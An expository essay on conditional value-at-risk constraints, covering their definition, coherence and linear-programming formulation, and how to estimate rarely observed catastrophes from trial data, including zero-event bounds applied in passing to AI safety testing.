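# Conditional value-at-risk constraints and the estimation of rarely observed catastrophes

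## What conditional value-at-risk measures and how it is optimised

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures risk as the mean loss in the worst given fraction of outcomes, for example the worst 5%. Bank regulators use it under the name expected shortfall. CVaR grew out of dissatisfaction with an older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), which is the loss at which that worst fraction begins. Rockafellar and Uryasev named CVaR and gave a practical method for optimising it in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000). They wrote about portfolios and hedging, but noted that the method would also apply outside finance.

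Some users minimise CVaR directly, while others put a ceiling on it and optimise something else. A pension fund, for instance, might rule out every portfolio whose mean loss in the worst 5% of years exceeds a tenth of its assets, then choose the remaining portfolio with the highest expected return. Such a ceiling is attractive as a guard against catastrophe because it depends on how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how often they occur. For the same reason, applying it requires estimates of the outcomes that people have observed least. How much this undermines the ceiling depends on how CVaR is defined.

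### Value-at-risk and the mean of the tail

Let $X$ be a loss, meaning a random quantity in which larger values are worse (a gain is a negative loss). Let $\alpha$ be the confidence level, a number near 1 such as 0.95 or 0.99. Value-at-risk is the $\alpha$-quantile of the loss:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\{z : P(X \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least $\alpha$. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the tail, which is the worst $1-\alpha$ of outcomes.

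Suppose there are ten equally likely losses, 1 to 10, and $\alpha = 0.8$. VaR is 8, because a loss of 8 or less has probability exactly 0.8. The worst 20% of outcomes are 9 and 10, so CVaR is their mean, 9.5. If the loss of 10 were 1,000 instead, VaR would still be 8, but CVaR would rise to 504.5.

Whether that insensitivity of VaR is a defect depends on the data. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the example of "naked" options, which a trader sells without holding anything to cover them. These carry a very small chance of an extremely high loss, and VaR may miss it altogether. But the same authors point out that a measure which leaves out the far tail also leaves out the errors in a bad model of the far tail. They regard VaR estimates as statistically more stable, and they expect CVaR to do worse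 on new data if the modeller has got the tail wrong. (Bank regulators faced this trade-off when they moved from one measure to the other.)

A ceiling on VaR limits the probability of losses above that ceiling. $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) \le c$ holds exactly when $P(X > c) \le 1-\alpha$, which engineers call a chance constraint. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same level, so a CVaR ceiling of $c$ implies the same chance constraint. It also restricts the size of the losses beyond $c$.

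The definition gets more delicate at $\alpha = 0.85$. The worst 15% of outcomes now include all of the outcome 10, which has probability 10%, and only half of the outcome 9. Averaging over exactly that 15% gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.85}(X) = \frac{0.10 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9}{0.15} \approx 9.67.$$

VaR at this level is 9. The losses strictly above 9 have a mean of 10 but cover only 10% of outcomes, while the losses at or above 9 have a mean of 9.5 but cover 20%. Neither is the mean of the worst 15%, so "the mean loss beyond VaR", as many informal accounts describe CVaR, is incorrect here.

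Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, worked out this case in full. They call the mean of the losses strictly above VaR the "upper CVaR" and the mean of those at or above it the "lower CVaR". The true CVaR lies between them. For a continuous distribution all three agree, which is why the authors could use the simpler description in their first paper. They come apart when a single value carries positive probability (a probability atom) and the confidence level falls inside it. Lists of scenarios and finite samples consist of nothing but atoms, so this is the normal situation in computation. For the ten losses the figures are:

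| $\alpha$ | VaR | Lower CVaR | CVaR | Upper CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.67 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 10 | undefined |

The general rule for splitting the atom is a weighted average. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the tail that the atom at VaR fills:

$$\lambda = \frac{P(X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha) - \alpha}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \lambda\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}^{+}_\alpha,$$

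where $\mathrm{CVaR}^{+}_\alpha$ is the upper CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.85$ the share is $(0.90-0.85)/0.15$, or one third, and a third of 9 plus two thirds of 10 is 9.67 again. If VaR is already the largest possible loss, the upper CVaR does not exist and CVaR simply equals VaR, as in the last row of the table.

When the tail probability $1-\alpha$ is no larger than the probability of the worst outcome, as in the last row, CVaR equals the largest loss on the list, and raising the confidence level further does not change it. With $n$ equally likely scenarios, this happens as soon as $1-\alpha \le 1/n$.

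Just above $\alpha = 0.8$, VaR jumps from 8 to 9 and the upper CVaR from 9.5 to 10, whereas CVaR itself climbs smoothly from 9.5 to 10 as $\alpha$ goes from 0.8 to 0.9. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that this continuity holds for every loss with a finite tail mean. The reason is that CVaR is an average of VaR over all the stricter levels:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

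Moving $\alpha$ slightly changes the range of the integral slightly, so the average cannot jump. (Acerbi and Tasche write $X$ for profit and $\alpha$ for the tail fraction, so their version looks different. Sarykalin and colleagues print the integral from 0 to $\alpha$ although their $X$ is a loss; read literally, that would average the mild outcomes.)

Acerbi and Tasche also showed that the mean of the worst $1-\alpha$ of a sample converges to the true value as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile does not converge. In the example of ten losses at $\alpha = 0.8$, every number from 8 up to 9 splits the outcomes 80 to 20, so the sample quantile keeps switching between 8 and 9 however many draws one takes. The mean of the worst fifth still converges to 9.5, though in a sample of realistic size it can be far from that value.

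Rockafellar and Uryasev remark that when losses follow a normal distribution, it makes no difference whether one works with CVaR, VaR or the variance. At $\alpha = 0.95$, VaR is the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations and CVaR is the mean plus 2.063 standard deviations, so both depend only on the mean and standard deviation. The choice of measure begins to matter when the tail is heavier than normal or when individual loss values have positive probability.

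### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, approached the subject from the other end. They set out four properties that they thought a measure of risk ought to have, and called any measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the axiomatic theory of such measures. Writing $\rho(X)$ for the risk of a loss $X$, the properties are:

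- **Monotonicity.** If one loss is never larger than another, its risk is no larger: $X \le Y$ implies $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a certain loss $a$ adds $a$ to the risk: $\rho(X + a) = \rho(X) + a$.
- **Positive homogeneity.** Scaling a position scales its risk: $\rho(hX) = h\,\rho(X)$ for $h > 0$.
- **Subadditivity.** The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks: $\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$.

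Translation invariance lets us interpret $\rho(X)$ as an amount of capital. A firm that sets aside $\rho(X)$ in cash turns its loss into $X - \rho(X)$, whose risk is zero. Subadditivity means that pooling two positions never requires more capital than holding them separately. Without it, a firm could cut its required capital by splitting itself in two on paper.

Positive homogeneity is easier to dispute, since a holding ten times as large can be more than ten times as hard to sell quickly. Sarykalin and colleagues describe a variant, due to Rockafellar, that makes homogeneity optional and replaces subadditivity with convexity, which is also needed for optimisation. Convexity means that the risk of a mixture of holdings is at most the same mixture of their risks. When homogeneity holds, convexity and subadditivity are equivalent.

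VaR has the first three properties but not the fourth. For example, two bonds might default independently, each losing 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.95$, each bond has a VaR of 0, because its chance of no loss is 96%, which is above 95%. The chance of no loss on both is only $0.96^2 = 92.16\%$, so their joint VaR is 100, even though their individual VaRs sum to 0. Measured by VaR, spreading money over the two bonds therefore appears to create a risk that neither bond has alone.

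CVaR gives a saner answer. The worst 5% of outcomes for one bond consist of the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which nothing happens, so CVaR is $(0.04 \times 100)/0.05 = 80$. For the pair, both default with probability 0.16%, losing 200, and the other 4.84% of the tail comes from the cases in which one defaults, losing 100:

$$\frac{0.0016 \times 200 + 0.0484 \times 100}{0.05} = 103.2.$$

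That is well below the sum of 160.

The careless versions of the definition fail this test, which is the main reason to treat atoms carefully. The lower CVaR of one bond is just its overall mean, 4, because every outcome is at or above a VaR of 0. The lower CVaR of the pair is about 102. The upper CVaR passes in this example (100 for each bond, 200 for both), but fails after a small change. Suppose each bond also has a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000, as a separate outcome from the ordinary default. Its VaR is still 0, and the mean of its losses above 0 is about 341. The VaR of the pair is again 100, so the average excludes ordinary single defaults, and the mean of the losses above 100 is about 5,650. The true CVaR passes in this case too, with 280 for each bond and about 499 for the pair.

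Artzner and colleagues already knew that the lower version was not coherent. They proposed instead the worst conditional expectation, which is the largest mean loss over any event of probability greater than $1-\alpha$. It is coherent, but Acerbi and Tasche observe that it depends on more than the distribution of the loss. With the ten equally likely losses at $\alpha = 0.85$, an event of probability above 15% must contain at least two outcomes, so the worst conditional expectation is 9.5. If one attaches an irrelevant random number to each outcome, events can contain parts of outcomes, and the measure rises to 9.67 although the losses and their probabilities are unchanged. CVaR is 9.67 in both cases. The dependence on irrelevant detail makes the worst conditional expectation awkward to calculate and an odd basis for regulation.

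Acerbi and Tasche gave an elementary proof that CVaR is coherent for every distribution, and Rockafellar and Uryasev reached the same conclusion using earlier work by Georg Pflug. Another result, reported in *Expected shortfall and beyond* (Tasche, 2002), explains some of CVaR's standing. Among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of the loss, CVaR is the smallest that is never below VaR.

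### The minimisation formula

Computing CVaR from its definition takes two steps: find VaR, then average beyond it. That order is a nuisance in optimisation, because VaR moves whenever the decision changes, and it can move in jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev got round the problem by writing CVaR as the minimum of a simple function of a trial threshold $\eta$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_\eta \; g(\eta), \qquad g(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,E\big[(X-\eta)_+\big].$$

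Here $(X-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not.

To see where the minimum lies, raise $\eta$ by a tiny amount $d$. The first term goes up by $d$. In every outcome where the loss exceeds $\eta$, the excess shrinks by $d$, so the expected excess falls by $P(X > \eta)\,d$. The slope of $g$ is therefore

$$1 - \frac{P(X > \eta)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The slope is negative while more than $1-\alpha$ of the probability lies above $\eta$, and positive once less than $1-\alpha$ does. The function is lowest where the slope changes sign, which is VaR by definition.

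It remains to check that the value of $g$ at VaR is CVaR. Every loss in the tail is at least VaR, so the tail mean is VaR plus the mean excess over VaR within the tail. The tail contains all outcomes strictly above VaR and possibly part of an atom at VaR, which contributes zero excess. The mean excess within the tail is therefore $E[(X-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+]$ divided by the tail's probability, $1-\alpha$, which is the second term of $g$. Because the excess at VaR is zero, the formula also works for discrete losses, with no need to calculate how to split the atom.

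For the ten losses, $g$ takes these values:

| $\eta$ | $g(\eta)$ at $\alpha = 0.8$ | $g(\eta)$ at $\alpha = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.67 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

At $\alpha = 0.85$, $g$ has its minimum of 9.67 at $\eta = 9$. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the minimum is 9.5, and $g$ is flat from $\eta = 8$ to $\eta = 9$ because every threshold between them leaves exactly 20% of outcomes above it. VaR, as defined earlier, is the lower end of this range. The same calculation works for the two bonds. With $\eta = 100$, the expected excess is $0.0016 \times 100 = 0.16$, which gives $100 + 0.16/0.05 = 103.2$.

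### A ceiling as a set of linear inequalities

Since CVaR is the minimum of $g$, it is at most $c$ if some threshold $\eta$ satisfies $g(\eta) \le c$. An optimiser can therefore treat $\eta$ as another variable alongside the decision, without computing VaR or carrying out the inner minimisation.

Suppose that the decision is $x$ (say, the amounts to invest in each of several assets), and that there are $n$ equally likely scenarios, with loss $L_i(x)$ in scenario $i$. Introduce one auxiliary variable $u_i$ for each scenario to stand for the excess over $\eta$. The ceiling $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le c$ holds exactly when some $\eta$ and $u_1, \dots, u_n$ satisfy

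$$\eta + \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,n}\sum_{i=1}^n u_i \le c, \qquad u_i \ge L_i(x) - \eta, \qquad u_i \ge 0.$$

The last two conditions require $u_i$ to be at least the excess. Allowing a larger $u_i$ does not loosen the constraint, because it only makes the first inequality harder to satisfy. Plain inequalities thus replace the kinked function $(X-\eta)_+$. This formulation needs $n+1$ extra variables and $2n+1$ inequalities. If the scenarios are not equally likely, the probability of each replaces $1/n$.

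How hard the problem is to solve depends on the losses. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is a global one, if each $L_i$ is a convex function of $x$, the set of allowed decisions is convex, and the objective to be maximised is concave. It is a linear programme if each $L_i$ and the objective are linear and the allowed decisions are defined by linear inequalities. Standard software can solve very large linear programmes. Share portfolios usually meet these conditions, because the loss in each scenario is a weighted sum of the returns on the shares. When the losses are not convex in $x$, the inequalities still express the ceiling correctly, but a solver may stop at a decision that is only locally best.

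Rockafellar and Uryasev also assume that the decision does not alter the probabilities of the scenarios, which they describe as essential for their main results on convexity. This assumption holds for an investor too small to move the market but not, at least in this formulation, for a controller whose actions change how often dangerous situations arise.

Dividing money between the two bonds shows what convexity buys. Put a fraction $w$ of the money in the first bond and the rest in the second, so that the loss is $100w$ if only the first defaults, $100(1-w)$ if only the second does, and 100 if both do. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the two measures are

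$$\mathrm{VaR} = 100\min(w,\,1-w), \qquad \mathrm{CVaR} = 23.2 + 56.8\max(w,\,1-w).$$

CVaR is V-shaped, with its lowest point, 51.6, at an even split. VaR is an upside-down V that peaks at the even split and falls to 0 when all the money is in one bond. If the first bond pays slightly more interest, the investor wants $w$ to be as large as possible. A CVaR ceiling of 60 allows up to about 65% in the first bond. A VaR ceiling of 40 allows any $w$ below 0.4 or above 0.6 but forbids the diversified portfolios in between, so the investor's best choice is to put everything in the first bond. This problem is easy to see with two bonds, but with hundreds of assets the allowed region can break into many separate pieces that are hard to search. Sarykalin and colleagues say that software had made real progress on large VaR problems by 2008, though they still rated them as relatively difficult.

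Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, extended the method from minimising CVaR to maximising expected return under a ceiling on CVaR. They also allowed several ceilings at once. An investor can shape the tail by capping the mean loss in the worst 5% of cases at one figure and in the worst 1% at a higher one. Each ceiling adds its own threshold and set of auxiliary variables, but a linear problem stays linear.

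### CVaR as the worst mean after reweighting

CVaR has a second form, dual to the minimisation formula, in which a maximum over probabilities replaces the minimum over thresholds. Imagine an adversary who may change the probabilities of the outcomes in order to make the mean loss as large as possible, with one restriction: no outcome's probability may grow by a factor of more than $1/(1-\alpha)$. The largest mean that the adversary can reach is CVaR. In symbols, with $W$ the factor applied to each outcome,

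$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_W \; E[WX] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le W \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}, \quad E[W] = 1.$$

For the ten losses at $\alpha = 0.85$, the cap is $1/0.15$, or about 6.67. The adversary raises the probability of the loss of 10 from 0.1 to 0.667, the most the cap allows, and puts the remaining 0.333 on the loss of 9, which gives a mean loss of 9.67. For one of the two bonds at $\alpha = 0.95$, the cap is 20, so the adversary raises the default probability from 4% to 80%, which gives a mean loss of 80.

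The two forms agree for a reason that takes one line to write down. For any permitted $W$ and any threshold $\eta$,

$$E[WX] = \eta + E[W(X-\eta)] \le \eta + E[W(X-\eta)_+] \le \eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}E[(X-\eta)_+].$$

The first inequality follows from dropping the negative terms and the second from the cap on $W$, so every reweighted mean is at or below every value of $g$. If the adversary puts the full factor on outcomes above VaR, zero on outcomes below it, and the remainder on VaR itself, the reweighted mean equals the tail mean, which is also the minimum of $g$. Acerbi and Tasche use essentially these weights, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with a fractional weight on the atom at the threshold.

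Subadditivity follows directly. If $W$ denotes the weights that are worst for the sum $X + Y$, the CVaR of the sum is $E[WX] + E[WY]$. The same weights are permitted for $X$ alone and for $Y$ alone, though they need not be the worst for either, so the two terms are at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$ and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)$. This argument does not apply to VaR, which has no such representation.

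The dual form also implies that a CVaR ceiling of $c$ at $\alpha = 0.95$ is equivalent to a ceiling of $c$ on the mean loss under every set of probabilities that raises no outcome's estimated probability more than twentyfold. This is useful to anyone who distrusts their own estimates. If an analyst puts the chance of some disaster at 0.1% and the truth is 2%, the true mean loss is still at most $c$, provided that no other outcome's probability was underestimated by more than a factor of twenty.

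However, that protection works only by multiplying the probabilities already assigned to outcomes. When those probabilities come from a sample, an outcome that never occurred in the sample has probability zero, and no permitted reweighting can increase it. The linear inequalities have the same gap, since only listed scenarios have auxiliary variables.

Suppose ten observed losses are 1, 2, …, 10, and the process that generated them produces each of these values with probability 9.9% and a loss of 1,000 with probability 1%. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the true CVaR is $(0.01 \times 1{,}000 + 0.04 \times 10)/0.05 = 208$, while the sample CVaR is 10. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.99 increases the true CVaR to 1,000 but leaves the sample CVaR at 10, because the adversary already puts all the probability on the worst observed loss at $\alpha = 0.95$.

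## A plan with a one-in-10,000 catastrophe

Suppose a plan loses 10,000 with probability 0.0001 and otherwise loses nothing. The units could be money, lives or hours of lost service. The planner has set a ceiling of 25 on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$. Checking whether the plan meets this ceiling takes one line of arithmetic if the planner knows the true probability. It is much harder if the planner has only a record of trials, because most records of realistic length contain no catastrophe.

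### What the ceiling limits

Write $p$ for the probability of the catastrophe and $M$ for its size. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the catastrophe, with probability 0.01%, and another 4.99% in which nothing happens. CVaR is therefore $(0.0001 \times 10{,}000)/0.05 = 20$, and the plan passes. Whenever $p \le 1-\alpha$, the same reasoning gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{pM}{1-\alpha}.$$

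In *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, Mansouri (2026) derives the same expression from the minimisation formula, where $g(\eta)$ is lowest at $\eta = 0$ in this case.

The product $pM$ is the expected loss, so a CVaR ceiling of $c$ is equivalent to a limit of $c(1-\alpha)$ on expected loss. Here that limit is 1.25, and the plan's expected loss is 1. The same equivalence holds for any nonnegative loss that is zero with probability at least $\alpha$.

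People often choose a CVaR ceiling because they are especially averse to disasters, but the ceiling does not reflect that aversion for disasters rarer than $1-\alpha$. Losing 10,000 with probability one in 10,000, losing a million with probability one in a million and losing 100 with probability 1% all have a CVaR of 20. A planner who thinks losing a million is more than a hundred times as bad as losing 10,000 has to build that into the scale of losses or add a second ceiling at a stricter confidence level.

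Raising the confidence level changes the figures a great deal:

| $\alpha$ | CVaR of the plan | Largest $p$ that a ceiling of 25 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1 in 4 million |

The plan fails the constraint at a level of 0.99, but also raising the ceiling to 125 would restore the original limit on expected loss. At 0.9999 the catastrophe fills the whole tail, so CVaR equals its full size, 10,000, and would stay there if $p$ were larger. At levels below 0.9999, CVaR also depends on $p$; from 0.9999 up, it depends only on the size of the catastrophe.

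Whether an event is rarer than $1-\alpha$ also depends on the period over which the planner adds up losses. If the plan runs 1,000 times independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%, which is more than 5%, and the CVaR of the total loss is about 11,000. A planner who applies the ceiling to each run separately can therefore accept a programme whose worst 5% of outcomes all include a catastrophe.

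Ordinary losses complicate this because they share the tail with the catastrophe. If the other 4.99% of outcomes, which make up the rest of the tail, have a mean loss of 10 rather than zero, CVaR rises to about 30 and the plan fails the constraint. The planner can fix this by halving those ordinary losses, which lowers CVaR to 24.99 but leaves the catastrophe unchanged.

### The price of tail loss

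The planner usually maximizes some benefit subject to the ceiling. Suppose the plan can run at any intensity $x$, where $x = 1$ is the original version. The probability of catastrophe is proportional to intensity, so $p = 0.0001x$ and CVaR is $20x$. Let the benefit be $100x - 20x^2$, which grows more slowly as $x$ rises and peaks at $x = 2.5$. With CVaR capped at 25, the planner chooses $x = 1.25$.

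The constraint's multiplier is the rate at which the maximum benefit increases as the CVaR ceiling rises. At $x = 1.25$, increasing the intensity raises benefit at a rate of $100 - 40x = 50$ and CVaR at a rate of 20, so the multiplier is $50/20 = 2.5$. When Krokhmal and colleagues maximise expected return under a CVaR ceiling, the multiplier is the extra expected return per unit of extra tail loss allowed.

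The ceiling has the same effect as a penalty of 2.5 units of benefit per unit of CVaR. One unit of CVaR is 0.05 units of expected loss, so this is a penalty of 50 units of benefit per unit of expected loss. A planner with no ceiling who maximised $100x - 20x^2 - 50x$ would also choose $x = 1.25$. At this rate, the penalty for an extra one-in-a-million chance of the catastrophe is half a unit of benefit. Any change to the plan that adds more benefit than that for the same risk is worth including, even if the planner has to cut something else to stay within the ceiling.

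The multiplier depends on the size of the benefits, however. If every benefit doubles, the ceiling on tail loss keeps the planner at $x = 1.25$ and the multiplier doubles to 5. A fixed penalty of 50 per unit of expected loss would instead let tail loss rise with the benefits: the planner would go up to $x = 1.875$ and accept a catastrophe probability of about one in 5,300. Below the ceiling the multiplier is zero, so the constraint does nothing to discourage a move from $x = 1$ to $x = 1.25$, even though it makes the catastrophe 25% more likely.

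### Chance constraints and prohibitions

The chance constraint with the same numbers requires the probability of a loss above 25 to be at most 5%. The plan easily satisfies this, and it would still do so if the catastrophe had a probability of 5% and caused a loss of a billion.

Some planners replace a chance constraint with a CVaR ceiling for computational reasons. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that chance-constrained problems can be intractable. They construct convex substitutes that are conservative, meaning that every decision that satisfies the substitute also satisfies the original constraint. Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* present the CVaR ceiling as one such substitute, since it implies the chance constraint with the same threshold.

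The CVaR constraint can be a very conservative substitute for the chance constraint. In the example, the chance constraint allows $p$ up to one in 20, while the CVaR ceiling allows it only up to one in 8,000, which is 400 times stricter. This ratio equals $M/c$, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Whether the extra strictness is a drawback or the intended effect depends on why the planner wanted a constraint.

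A planner could also use a chance constraint to cap the probability of the catastrophe at one in 8,000. When $M$ is 10,000, this cap equals the CVaR ceiling. If $M$ turns out to be 20,000, the CVaR ceiling tightens to one in 16,000, while the chance constraint stays at one in 8,000.

An outright prohibition requires $p = 0$. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, includes categorical prohibitions and specifies that they "cannot be exchanged for business benefit". This amounts to an infinite multiplier, since no benefit, however large, justifies an exception. But a prohibition on an outcome, taken literally, would rule out almost every significant plan, since few have a catastrophe probability of exactly zero. Prohibitions on actions are more workable. One example in *R-BED* is a server check that rejects any refund above a limit, whatever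 the AI model has written. Such a barrier can also cap the loss. If it limited the plan's worst loss to 1,000, CVaR would fall from 20 to 2.

### One thousand trials

So far the planner has known $p$. Suppose instead that they have run 1,000 independent trials under the conditions in which the plan will operate. The probability of no catastrophe in any of them is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. The worst 5% of the sample is 50 trials, so a single catastrophe makes the empirical CVaR $10{,}000/50 = 200$:

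| Catastrophes in 1,000 trials | Probability | Empirical CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 200 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 400 or more |

The mean number of catastrophes is 0.1, so the mean estimate is $0.1 \times 200 = 20$, which is correct. But no sample of this size can produce an estimate between 0 and 200, so a correct mean is little use to someone who has only one sample.

Mansouri proves that when losses lie between 0 and $M$, changing one record can move the empirical CVaR by up to $M/(n(1-\alpha))$, provided the tail holds at least one record. That bound is 200 here, and the example reaches it. (The paper is about differential privacy, a way of publishing results that hides whether any one person's record was in the data. This is hardest when a single record can change the result this much.) The quantity $n(1-\alpha)$, which is 50 here, acts as the effective sample size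 for CVaR.

A planner who compares the empirical CVaR directly with the ceiling rejects this acceptable plan about 10% of the time. A worse plan with $p = 0.0005$ has a true CVaR of 100, four times the ceiling, yet the planner approves it 61% of the time.

The standard error of the estimate falls slowly with more trials. It is about $2{,}000/\sqrt{n}$, or 63 for 1,000 trials. Reducing it to 2, a tenth of the true value, takes a million trials, about 100 of which would end in catastrophe. Importance sampling can reduce the number of trials needed when a simulator can produce the catastrophe, but many catastrophes have no such simulator.

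At stricter confidence levels, the estimate is also wrong on average. At $\alpha = 0.9999$, the tail of a 1,000-trial sample is a tenth of one trial, so the empirical CVaR is the largest observed loss. That is 0 in 90.5% of samples and 10,000 in the rest, with a mean of about 950 against a true value of 10,000. Empirical CVaR is never too high on average. It is the minimum of $g$ as calculated from the sample, and because the threshold is chosen separately for each sample, the mean of the minimum is at most the minimum of the mean, which is the true CVaR.

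### The zero-event bound

A clean record still contains some information, because it would be surprising if $p$ were large. The probability of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. Take the 95% upper bound on $p$ to be the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $p$ is any larger than this, a clean record has less than a 5% chance. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, and said it was accurate for more than 30 cases.

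After 1,000 clean trials, $p$ could be as high as 0.003. The plan's CVaR could then be $0.003 \times 10{,}000/0.05 = 600$, although the empirical CVaR is 0. To certify that the plan meets the CVaR ceiling of 25, the planner needs $3/n$ to be at most one in 8,000, which takes about 24,000 clean trials. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the same ceiling requires 120,000 clean trials.

Even the plan in the example would probably fail this test, although its true CVaR is under the ceiling. When $p = 0.0001$, the chance of 24,000 trials without a catastrophe is only 9%. A fairer test would allow some catastrophes and pass the plan if there were too few for $p$ to plausibly exceed one in 8,000. But the plan's true probability is so close to that limit that it would need a little over half a million trials for an even chance of passing.

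All of these figures assume that the catastrophe costs 10,000. If it might cost 50,000, the bound after 1,000 clean trials is 3,000 rather than 600, and certifying the ceiling takes 120,000 trials rather than 24,000. The trials contain no information about this cost because the catastrophe never happened, so $M$ has to come from another source, such as engineering knowledge, a contractual limit on liability or the total amount at stake.

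The evidence needed for the three rules differs accordingly:

| Rule | Largest $p$ allowed | Clean trials to certify it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss above 25 at most 5% of the time | 1 in 20 | about 60 | none |
| CVaR at most 25 at $\alpha = 0.95$ | 1 in 8,000 | about 24,000 | an upper limit on $M$ |
| Prohibition | 0 | no number is enough | a proof or a reliable barrier |

Proof can also help with the less demanding rules. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers software that must fail at most once in a billion runs. Certifying this by testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof rules out failure on most inputs, the tester only has to sample the rest. If a proof ruled out catastrophe in 99% of the plan's operating conditions, the catastrophe rate in the other 1% could be as high as one in 80 without exceeding the ceiling, and 240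 clean trials within that 1% would certify that the plan meets it. The tester must be able to sample from the unproved conditions and must know how common they are.

Srivastava suggests a similar reduction in testing for systems with safeguards. The framework separates the probability of a failure from the probability that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm. Testers can then provoke failures and check whether the safeguards hold. If failures occur in 1% of uses, this again takes 240 clean tests instead of 24,000, provided that the provoked failures resemble the real ones.

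Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-event calculation to safety tests of AI models and asks how far a result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. For example, the plan fails with a CVaR of 40 at $p = 0.0002$ and passes at $p = 0.0001$. A thousand clean trials multiply the odds on the higher rate by only 0.90, while one catastrophe in 1,000 trials multiplies them by 1.81. Kaur shows that this imbalance reverses for common failures. When the question is whether a rate has halved, a clean record of $n$ trials is the stronger evidence if the higher rate exceeds about $0.69/n$. For failures that occur 1% of the time, 299 clean trials are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%.

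Using the upper bound at all may also be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative 95% bounds can backfire when used in a later decision, and recommends a prior distribution that expresses existing knowledge. Suppose a new plan with 1,000 clean trials would replace an old one that had 20 catastrophes of the same size in 100,000 trials. The upper bound on CVaR is 600 for the new plan and about 58 for the old one. A planner who picks the plan with the smaller upper bound keeps the old one, even if engineers have good reason to think that the new one removes the cause of most of those catastrophes.

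The Bayesian alternative uses the posterior mean of $p$, because CVaR is proportional to $p$ in this range. But with so little data, the prior largely determines the answer. After 1,000 clean trials, a uniform prior on $p$ gives a CVaR of 200. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when assuming little, gives 100. A prior worth 10,000 earlier trials with one catastrophe gives 18, and the plan passes. That last prior may be legitimate, but anyone who approves the plan because of it is relying mostly on the earlier experience and should be able to say what it was.

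A harder case is a catastrophe that the planner hasn't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts upper bounds on the combined probability of all failure modes that testing has not yet revealed. One of the bounds uses the number of failure modes seen exactly once, because when many have appeared only once, there are probably others still unseen. The paper checks the bounds by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from 4,961 whose failures had already been classified, so that the true unseen probability could be calculated each time. The bounds cover the probability of unseen failures but not the size of the losses, so to bound CVaR the planner would also need a maximum loss for failures that nobody has described.

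### Bounds for losses that vary

The zero-event bound holds for any loss between 0 and $M$, even one with more than two possible values, provided that every trial had zero loss. In most real records the losses vary, so the planner instead needs a bound on the gap between the empirical CVaR and the true CVaR.

Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved such a bound for losses confined to a known range. With $M$ as the width of the range, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

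$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha \le M\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{(1-\alpha)\,n}}.$$

The width is proportional to the maximum loss. Halving the width takes four times as many trials, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies it by $\sqrt{5}$. For 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, the width is about 6,400 at $\alpha = 0.95$ and about 14,300 at $\alpha = 0.99$. The larger width is useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

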